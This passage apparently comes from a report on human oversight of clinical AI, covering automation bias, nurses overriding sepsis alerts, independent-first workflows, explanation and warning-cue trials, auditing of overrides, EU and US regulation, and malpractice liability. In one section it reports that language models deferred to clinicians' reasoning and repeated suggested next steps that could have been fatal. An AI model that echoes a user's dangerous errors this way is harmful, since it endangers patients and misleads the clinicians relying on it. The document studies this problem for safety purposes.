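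Even careful doctors can accept AI advice uncritically, partly because of how the screen is designed. If the recommendation is already there when a doctor opens the record, she may look for reasons to agree with it instead of forming her own view. If the screen shows only a risk score, she has to search the notes and laboratory results to work out what raised it. The registration of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* also lists fatigue on long shifts and financial incentives that favour efficiency among the likely causes of uncritical acceptance.

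### Nurses told to follow an alert

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was receiving an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not get rid of much fluid, so the extra fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

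Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, followed a sepsis alert that she believed was wrong because she thought the software had failed to take the patient's leukaemia into account. *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, says she understood that she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which carried a small risk of infection, and the test was negative.

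UC Davis gave a different account of its rules, saying that the sepsis protocol was recommended but not required, and that nurses did not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". Both accounts may be sincere. But nurses act on the rules they believe apply, so permission to override an algorithm does not help patients if nurses don't know they have it.

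The union National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they were allowed to override the algorithm, 31% said they were not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on this issue, and the answers reflect nurses' beliefs, not the actual rules. Press accounts are also one-sided, since a nurse who wrongly dismissed a true alert is unlikely to tell a reporter.

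### Five conditions

Hart could examine the patient, knew what the fluids might do to her, and was willing to refuse. He had nobody to appeal to, and a doctor overheard only by luck. Beebe also had her own view, but she could not see why the alert had gone off and thought she might be punished for ignoring it. Their cases suggest most of what clinicians need for the final say to be more than a formality.

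| Condition | Sign that it is missing | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Clinicians approve hard cases as quickly as easy ones. | Send each clinician fewer recommendations. |
| Access to the evidence | An alert shows a score but not the readings behind it. | Show the readings, with a link to the full record. |
| A judgement formed independently | The advice is on the screen before the clinician has examined the patient. | Hide it until she has recorded her own view. |
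| Freedom to refuse without penalty | Only overrides need a reason, or staff expect punishment for a wrong one. | Ask for equally short reasons either way, and protect refusals made in good faith. |
| Someone to call | An objection goes no further than the person who gave the order. | Name a senior clinician whom anyone may call at any hour. |

The protection has to cover refusals that turn out to be wrong. A nurse can't know which of her refusals will be wrong, so if the hospital protects her only when she is right, she will follow the alert whenever she has any doubt. She may still worry about being blamed in court, since hospital policy can't entirely prevent that.

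Time is the hardest condition to meet. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false. Evaluating every one took staff away from patients they already knew were at high risk. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, said it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and leaves decisions to the care team. But requiring staff to check everything can leave them too little time to check carefully.

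An alert can also prompt an examination instead of a treatment, which leaves the nurse to interpret the findings. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston uses a model called Concern in this way. It predicts that a patient is getting worse based on how often nurses check on the patient and what they write, such as "seems off". Becker's Hospital Review reports that in initial results it gave warning 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. One possible weakness is that if nurses visit a patient more often because the score is high, the extra visits could push the score higher still. The increase would then reflect the model's own earlier output rather than new concern from the nurses.

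Hospitals sometimes have to reject a whole system. For about a year, UC Davis piloted BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs. Beebe, who is also a union representative, found its alerts vague and said that nurses noticed trouble in the sickest patients much sooner than the device did. The hospital decided not to adopt the sensor because its alerts had no clear advantage over the existing monitors.

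### Judging before seeing the advice

In an independent-first workflow, the clinician records her own judgement before seeing the AI's. Many of the melanoma clinicians interviewed by Partridge and colleagues already worked this way. One family doctor described making a point of examining every patient's skin before any AI analysis. A dermatologist said that if you click the AI button first, you never find out what you would have thought yourself.

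Some clinicians used the AI mainly for reassurance. One experienced skin-imaging specialist said that it might catch something she had missed, but that this shouldn't happen if she had done her own examination properly. A clinician with that attitude will keep her independence but may also dismiss good advice. Newer staff were more likely to let the AI guide them from the start, although one said she relied on it less as she examined more skin.

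*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. In the trial, 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 were randomly assigned to see the AI's analysis first, and 43 to write down their own answers first, which they could then revise. The AI-first group scored 85%, and the other group scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw the advice. The three-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

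This is evidence that going first doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. It is not a good test of going first as a safeguard, because the AI alone scored at least as well as either group and nobody had planted errors in its advice. When advice is mostly right, anything that makes doctors follow it more closely will tend to raise their scores. Among the doctors who went first, the advice raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

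*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found much the same in a smaller comparison. Five specialists diagnosed cases before seeing the AI's suggestions, and three used the AI throughout. The three did about as well as the five and sometimes better, but with so few people, individual skill could easily explain the difference.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first may therefore make clinicians more likely to override the AI both when it is wrong and when it is right.

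Whether going first helps patients depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it leads a doctor to override 60% of wrong advice instead of 40%, but also 5% of right advice instead of 3%. Her patients then gain only if the AI is wrong in more than about 9% of cases. If the AI is wrong less often than that, the case for going first depends on other benefits, such as regular practice in deciding alone.

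Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice also takes time. In Everett's trial, it added 57 seconds per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who were supposed to answer first but had not followed the procedure. At that rate, a doctor seeing 20 patients a day would need about another half hour. If physicians skip steps in a supervised one-hour session, some will surely do so on a busy ward, perhaps by typing "unsure" to make the advice appear. A hospital might therefore require a first judgement only for decisions where an error would be serious and a minute's delay would be safe.

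### Keeping the AI's opinion independent

A second opinion is worth less if the adviser has already heard the first. In Everett's trial, the physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently, but it didn't always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first.

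Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 21 configurations of eight language models and 61 published hospital cases. Each model first analysed the case alone, then again after reading a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

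Some models also repeated dangerous suggestions. The researchers had added next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose, and experts rated how much harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could have been fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro, set to reason at length, repeated 11%. If an AI repeated a doctor's mistaken suggestion, she would probably become more confident in it.

Hiding the doctor's reasoning from the AI altogether would also have a drawback. When the models read an expert's reasoning, they included the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often, although part of that gain came from copying a list that contained the answer. It would be sensible for the doctor and the AI to answer separately from the same facts before comparing their answers. If the software can't keep the two answers separate, the doctor can at least tell the AI that she is unsure. In the three models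 on which Lopez and colleagues tested this, doing so recovered the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. The design can require users to record their own judgement first, make them wait before the advice appears, or show the advice only on request. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three with 199 people recruited online, who chose ingredients to replace in meals with help from a simulated AI. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice appeared immediately with an explanation, but they still followed some of it. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

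Choosing ingredients is very different from treating patients, and making advice available only on request does not seem to be enough to protect doctors from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and deliberate errors in its advice still lowered their scores. The poor ratings also matter, because clinicians tend to work around software that annoys them.

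### Explanations

An AI's explanations may not help clinicians catch more of its errors, although many people expect them to. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 US clinicians who judged why patients had acute breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the researchers also showed which parts of the X-ray the model had used, the drop was 9.1 points, and the improvement could be due to chance. The highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, but this didn't reliably stop the clinicians from following the advice.

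Language models can produce written explanations, which might work better than coloured patches on an X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI.

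Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 30% of cases if they saw the reasoning and in 25% to 31% if they saw no explanation. The reasoning increased acceptance of right diagnoses to between 91% and 94%. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, versus 75% otherwise), so some of the radiologists' gain came from better advice. When all three versions of the advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference.

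The list had a worse effect. When the first diagnosis on it was wrong, radiologists chose that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. A list of five diagnoses may look so complete that doctors stop considering others. This is a concern for OpenEvidence and similar apps, which also answer with a list, although newer models make fewer errors than GPT-4 did.

### Warning cues and the second machine

Another approach is to tell the clinician which advice to doubt. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted as a preprint in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, as well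 as a traffic light for each recommendation.

The colour came from three language models that rated their confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is promising, but it averages over right and wrong advice and doesn't show which of the two cues helped.

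It also leaves open whether the physicians thought more carefully or just obeyed the light. A light can make a doctor check red advice more closely and other advice less closely. Suppose that without it she corrects 40 of every 100 pieces of wrong advice, and that with it she corrects 60% of the wrong advice marked red and 20% of the rest. If the light marks 80 of the 100 red, she corrects 48 of those and 4 of the others, for a total of 52. If it marks only 40 red, she corrects 24 and 12, for a total of 36, which is fewer than without the light. With these numbers, the light helps only if it marks more than half of the wrong advice red.

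Real errors may be harder for the three raters to catch than the planted ones. The raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 was also the adviser. In the trial it judged mistakes that the researchers had written, but in practice it would judge its own, and it might miss them for the same reasons it made them. The other two models come from different companies, but they were trained on much of the same medical literature and could miss some of the same errors.

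So a warning cue probably moves part of the doctor's dependence to a second machine. This can still be worthwhile, even if she has stopped checking for errors herself. But she needs her own knowledge to decide what to do when the light is red and to notice wrong advice when it is green. Researchers could measure the dependence by showing some physicians a green light on wrong advice and by testing others after taking the light away.

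A much simpler cue is a label showing where an opinion came from. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms that either an AI system or another radiologist had already marked. They corrected an AI error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the AI had read first, and in 13.6% when they didn't know. The label contains no information about the particular mammogram, so it can't steer them towards a wrong answer the way a green light can, but it might make them too suspicious of correct marks.

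### Auditing the final say

Many hospitals could easily count how often their clinicians override the AI, but they couldn't tell from that count alone whether the overrides help. In an invented example, two wards each receive 1,000 pieces of AI advice, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed right advice | 870 | 820 |
| Followed wrong advice | 30 | 80 |
| Correct overrides | 70 | 20 |
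| Wrong overrides | 30 | 80 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions in total | 60 | 160 |

Clinicians on both wards override 10% of the advice. Their overrides cut wrong decisions from 100 to 60 on Ward A but raise them to 160 on Ward B. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the wards apart, and setting a target for that rate could make decisions worse on either ward.

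In the mammography experiment, Sossavi and colleagues recorded 446 wrong first opinions in 1,760 readings, with AI and human first readers combined. The second readers corrected 213 of them but changed 68 of the 1,314 right opinions to wrong ones, which left 301 errors. Most of the improvement came from removing false alarms. The second readers found the cancer in 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it, but they dismissed it in 13 of the 316 where the first reader had found it. An audit should therefore count dangerous errors, such as missed cancers, separately from inconvenient ones, such as false alarms.

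A hospital can review a sample of cases instead of all of them. Ward A could check all 100 overrides and a random 150 of the 900 agreements. If it found five errors among the 150, it would estimate 30 among the 900, but the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 68. The ward's correct-override rate could then be anywhere from 51% to 88%. It would need to combine several months of samples to draw conclusions about the ward, and far more to judge one doctor.

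Finding out who was right is harder than counting. If a doctor overrides a finding of "no cancer", the patient gets a biopsy that shows who was right. If the doctor agrees with the finding, nobody looks further, and a missed cancer may take two years to appear. Checking only the results that come back quickly would therefore make agreement look safer than it is. For treatments, the outcome may never show who was right. Hart's patient did not get the fluids, so nobody knows how they would have affected her. In such cases the hospital can ask two senior clinicians to judge the record without seeing the AI's advice or the decision, though they can use only what somebody wrote down.

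The log can also miss disagreement. When Beebe drew the blood, a simple count would have recorded that she agreed with the alert. After the negative test, she would have looked like a nurse who had failed to spot a false alarm, when she had spotted it but felt unable to act. A button for "followed, but I disagree" would distinguish compliance from agreement, provided that staff could press it without getting into trouble.

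An independent-first workflow makes the audit more useful because it records what the clinician thought before she saw the advice. If she started with the right answer and gave it up, the hospital should look at how the advice is presented and how much pressure she is under to accept it. If her first answer was also wrong, she may need teaching or more practice with the AI off. If she kept the right answer but somebody overruled her, the hospital should change who can overrule her.

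## What laws, professional bodies and courts require

Within the law, a hospital decides which staff may overrule an AI system. Most of the rules concern clinicians' authority and are much vaguer about how competent clinicians must be. The European Union's rules cover both, but do not take effect for most medical AI until 2028.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Medical AI falls into this class if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most diagnostic and decision-support software meets this condition, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. A general chatbot whose maker does not intend it for medical use may fall outside the class, even if doctors ask it about patients every day.

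According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, from the Commission's online edition of the Act, manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
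- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

These abilities would help a doctor notice an error and give her the authority to act on it. They do not include knowing the right action to take, which is knowledge a manufacturer can hardly give its users.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and manufacturers only have to enable users to stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice lowered scores even among the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on manufacturers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a manufacturer can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how much time a doctor has for each recommendation.

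The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. On the night Mr Osei developed sepsis, the nurse lacked the authority to treat him and the resident lacked the time. If the hospital had assigned oversight of the alerts to either of them alone, it would arguably have broken this rule.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not define competence or specify how hospitals should measure it. An endoscopist may be competent when a hospital adopts the software and much less so three years later. The hospital's duty to assign oversight to someone competent plausibly lasts as long as she oversees the system, but the article does not require the hospital to test how well she performs without it.

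Hospitals must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. A hospital that wants to check whether its radiologists were right to agree with the AI would need to keep the logs longer, since a missed cancer can take two years to appear.

### When the European duties begin

The duties for medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them by a year. The preamble to the official version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

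| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties can be limited because device law already gives equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses that the Act lists separately, which include triage of emergency patients |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

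Article 26 applies to a system already in use before the article's start date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards or the system is intended for public authorities. A private clinic that buys detection software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to follow the article. This will depend largely on whether regulators treat a routine software update as a significant change.

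The Commission could use its power to limit duties under Article 14 if it decided that existing device law already requires enough human oversight in a product's design. This power does not cover Article 26, so the Commission could not use it to release hospitals from assigning competent people. The rules may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. Manufacturers had wanted a single set of rules, and their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), complained in May that industrial AI had been exempted but medical devices had not.

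Since February 2025, hospitals and other organisations that use AI have had a duty concerning their staff's competence, which the Omnibus weakened. They originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures that support the development of this understanding, but they need not guarantee any particular level. According to the preamble, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden for small firms. The weaker duty is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot, but it also applies to hospitals.

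### The American exemption for software a doctor can check

US law makes the clinician's ability to check some software a reason not to regulate it. In December 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

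1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

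Colonoscopy software fails the first condition because it analyses images, so it remains a device. A program that warns that a patient may develop sepsis within hours would probably fail the fourth, because the FDA considers professionals unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is urgent. The FDA also notes that automation bias increases in such situations. A chatbot that suggests diagnoses from typed symptoms could meet all four conditions.

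The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and on which patients. The software should also point out missing or unusual data about the patient being treated. This information could help a doctor who has time to read it and knows enough to understand its implications.

The exemption relies on the doctor to catch errors that a regulator might otherwise have looked for before the software went on sale. But a doctor can see the basis for advice and still miss the fault in it. The dermatology physicians could read CORA's sources, yet they often gave up a right answer when a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one. If a doctor has also lost the skill to judge the advice, there may be no effective check on it.

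The exemption also depends on the software's intended use. Dr Reyes consulted a chatbot about a man with sudden chest pain, the kind of urgent decision the FDA has in mind. But if the maker intends the chatbot for non-urgent questions, one doctor's use of it in an emergency does not necessarily make it a device. The law also does not require her hospital to give her time for the review that the exemption depends on.

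The FDA replaced its criticized 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An example is software that recommends one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and earlier treatment.

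The change matters less for safety than it may seem, because a list does not necessarily make doctors think harder. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list.

The new guidance is harder to interpret for urgent decisions. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the wording under which software for such decisions automatically failed the third condition, but added a discussion of urgency under the fourth. Unlike the guidance, the four conditions are in the statute and therefore binding, but they apply to software makers and place no duty on clinicians or hospitals.

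### State laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, protects clinicians' authority over whether an insurer will pay for treatment. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and an AI system may not. The law therefore requires competence as well as authority. Insurers may still let AI approve requests, which is sensible because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated.

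The law does not set a minimum time for the clinician's review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a simple algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. Doctors who sign denials that quickly have the authority to decide, but they cannot be using their clinical competence.

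Texas's SB 1188 of 2025 lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence, review the records AI creates and tell their patients. An Illinois law of the same year forbids therapists to let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan AI produces. Utah, by contrast, has a pilot programme for AI prescription renewals.

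The Texas and Illinois laws require clinicians to review what the AI produces, but they do not stop employers from punishing clinicians who reject it. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who drew blood because she feared discipline, would have needed protection from such punishment. Laws on whistleblowers or professional conduct might help a nurse in her position, but probably only after her employer had disciplined her.

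### What professional and ethics bodies recommend

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, adopted in Porto in October 2025, calls for a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician reviews all AI output and has the final say before it affects a patient's care. It also calls for physicians to maintain their core skills, and for employers to support them with simulation, periodic practice and written procedures for working when the AI fails.

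Taken literally, the rule on authority would forbid some arrangements that seem to work. In the Swedish MASAI trial, for example, AI determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram, and no physician reviewed that choice first. The association's preamble accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently under human accountability, which is hard to reconcile with a review of all output. The rule also reserves final authority for physicians, although a nurse is often the first person able to see that an alert is wrong. Other professionals are to be "adequately consulted", but that would not tell a nurse whether she may refuse an order during a night shift.

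The American Medical Association adopted policies on AI in June 2026. According to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), the association will work on standards for how developers validate decision-support software, how the software cites its evidence and how well it explains its recommendations. The association also opposes replacing physicians' review of insurance coverage with AI, and wants regular audits of insurers' AI tools. These policies would give physicians better information and protect their authority, but they do less for the skill physicians need to judge that information.

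The German Ethics Council addressed that problem in its 2023 report, which warned that doctors could lose theoretical knowledge and practical experience as AI took over parts of their work, and recommended measures to prevent this. It also rejected replacing doctors completely with AI, even where staff are scarce. The World Medical Association's proposals are more useful to a hospital because they name specific measures, although no trial has shown that these preserve skill in clinicians who use AI.

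None of the three documents is law. The World Medical Association addresses its members and the wider health sector, the American policies guide the work and lobbying of the association that adopted them, and the German council advises parliament and government. The documents can still have legal effects, because experts may cite them when a court has to decide what a careful doctor would have done, and a hospital can write them into its employment contracts.

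### Liability in four cases

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally must show that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused harm. The details of the law vary between countries, but the same four combinations of advice and decision arise in all of them.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor followed it | The patient usually has no reason to sue. | The doctor may be liable if a careful colleague would have noticed the error. |
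| The doctor rejected it | The doctor may be liable if a careful colleague would have accepted the advice. | If she chose the right action instead, the patient usually has no reason to sue. |

In a 2019 article in *JAMA*, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out that courts apply the standard of care by asking whether the doctor gave accepted treatment, not whether the AI was right. If an AI system correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a drug and the doctor gives the normal dose instead, she is probably safe from liability, even if the patient would have done better with the high dose. If she follows a similar high-dose recommendation and it turns out to be wrong, she has departed from accepted treatment and could be held liable.

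On this view, the safest course for a doctor is to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, which would waste much of its value. But if using a particular system became part of accepted practice, a doctor could need a good reason to reject its advice or to work without it, and a hospital that scheduled sessions without AI might have to justify them to a court.

Liability also does little to encourage correct overrides. When Dr Reyes withheld the heparin and saved Mr Abbott, there was no injury and so no lawsuit. If she had rejected correct advice and a patient had died, the family's lawyer could have read exactly what she was told in the software's log. Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and she is right about 95 of them. If she accepts all the flags, 95 patients have an unnecessary second scan, and few if any will sue. If she dismisses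 them all, five patients may have strong claims against her. Fear of liability therefore encourages her to accept the flags, at least where following a false alarm does little visible harm.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that radiologists have some reason for this fear. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then decided whether he had met his duty of care. The study had 1,334 participants, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology AI. Each disease had five versions of the story, so about 133 people on average read each version.

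The brain bleed figures come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, and the lung cancer figures come from AZmed and 2 Minute Medicine.

| What participants read about AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The radiologist used no AI. | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality. | 50.0% | 63.5% |
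| The AI found the abnormality. | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the AI also missed the abnormality, about as many participants blamed the radiologist as when he used no AI, and the small differences could be due to chance. Many more blamed him when the AI had correctly flagged the abnormality and he disagreed. Some of this extra blame is fair, because he had a warning that the radiologist without AI did not.

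The warning should count for less when the AI often raises false alarms. When some participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. A hospital that audits its AI system could therefore help its doctors in court as well as its patients, because it would have figures showing why a careful radiologist dismisses many alarms.

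In an earlier experiment, described in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, US adults judged a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose with advice from AI. They judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice, especially advice to give standard care, even if the dose was wrong and harmed the patient. They still supported physicians who had followed advice to depart from standard care. If real jurors think the same way, the legal scholars' prediction may be too pessimistic about doctors who follow such advice.

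Jurors also seem to care how a doctor reached a decision. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a second study by Bernstein's group, had 282 participants, according to its abstract. In its scenario, a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible injury. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, while in another he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

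Participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after the single reading, according to *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026). This increase is relative, as in a rise from 50% to nearly 75%, for example. The error and the injury were the same in both versions, so participants were responding to the procedure. This gives doctors a legal reason to record their own judgement first, besides any benefit to their skills.

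However, the result shows only that reading twice protects the radiologist. The experiment did not test whether it helps the patient, because nobody read a scan and the fictional radiologist missed the bleed both times. Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer, and said that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

All these participants read a short account of a case and gave their own opinion, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Many claims also settle before a jury hears them. The direction of the results is therefore more informative than the exact percentages. The radiology experiments tested only missed abnormalities, so they do not show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and exposed a healthy patient to a dangerous treatment.

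### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. She compares the human operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the companies behind it, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

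A clinician with the final say can easily be held responsible for advice she had no time to check. A doctor who receives 80 recommendations and has time to check 35 is officially responsible for all of them. If one she didn't check harms a patient, the record will include her signature on the order but not her employer's decision about her workload. The manufacturer can also argue that it sold the tool to support doctors, not to make decisions. In the United States, the learned intermediary doctrine often releases makers of drugs and devices from warning patients directly if they have adequately warned the doctor. Courts have not yet settled how far the doctrine applies to AI software.

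Mr Abbott's case shows that the clinician who signs an order may not be the one most at fault for it. On the nights when the chest-pain protocol or the pre-filled order screen led to the heparin, the hospital or the software's maker could have prevented the error more easily than Dr Reyes could. She bore more of the fault on the night she measured his blood pressure in only one arm.

The World Medical Association says that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician, but also that liability should be shared in proportion to each party's role. These positions can fit together if responsibility means a duty to the patient and liability means paying for harm, though a court or an insurer might not make that distinction.

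Proposals for sharing liability mostly assign it to whoever could have prevented the harm. The doctor would be liable for skipping a check that she had the time and knowledge to make. The hospital would be liable for workload, training and protocols, and for continuing to use a system that its own audits showed to be unsafe. The manufacturer would be liable for defects and for error rates it knew about but did not disclose. This arrangement resembles the "multi-actor responsibility" that Ziethmann and colleagues propose, but adds compensation.

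The European Union has already increased manufacturers' liability. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Patients must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts may presume either point if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. A mistake by someone else, such as a doctor, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. But a wrong answer does not prove a defect, since even a good system is sometimes wrong. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and national law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals.

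Sharing liability may lead a doctor to check AI advice less carefully, because she pays less for errors. But her licence, her reputation and her concern for her patients also give her reasons to be careful, and liability cannot make her check more than she has time for. A hospital that bears part of the cost has a reason to give her that time. Sharing liability may also mean that a patient has to sue three parties who blame each other. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting the patient claim the full amount from the hospital, which would then recover the other parties' shares.

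### What courts have decided

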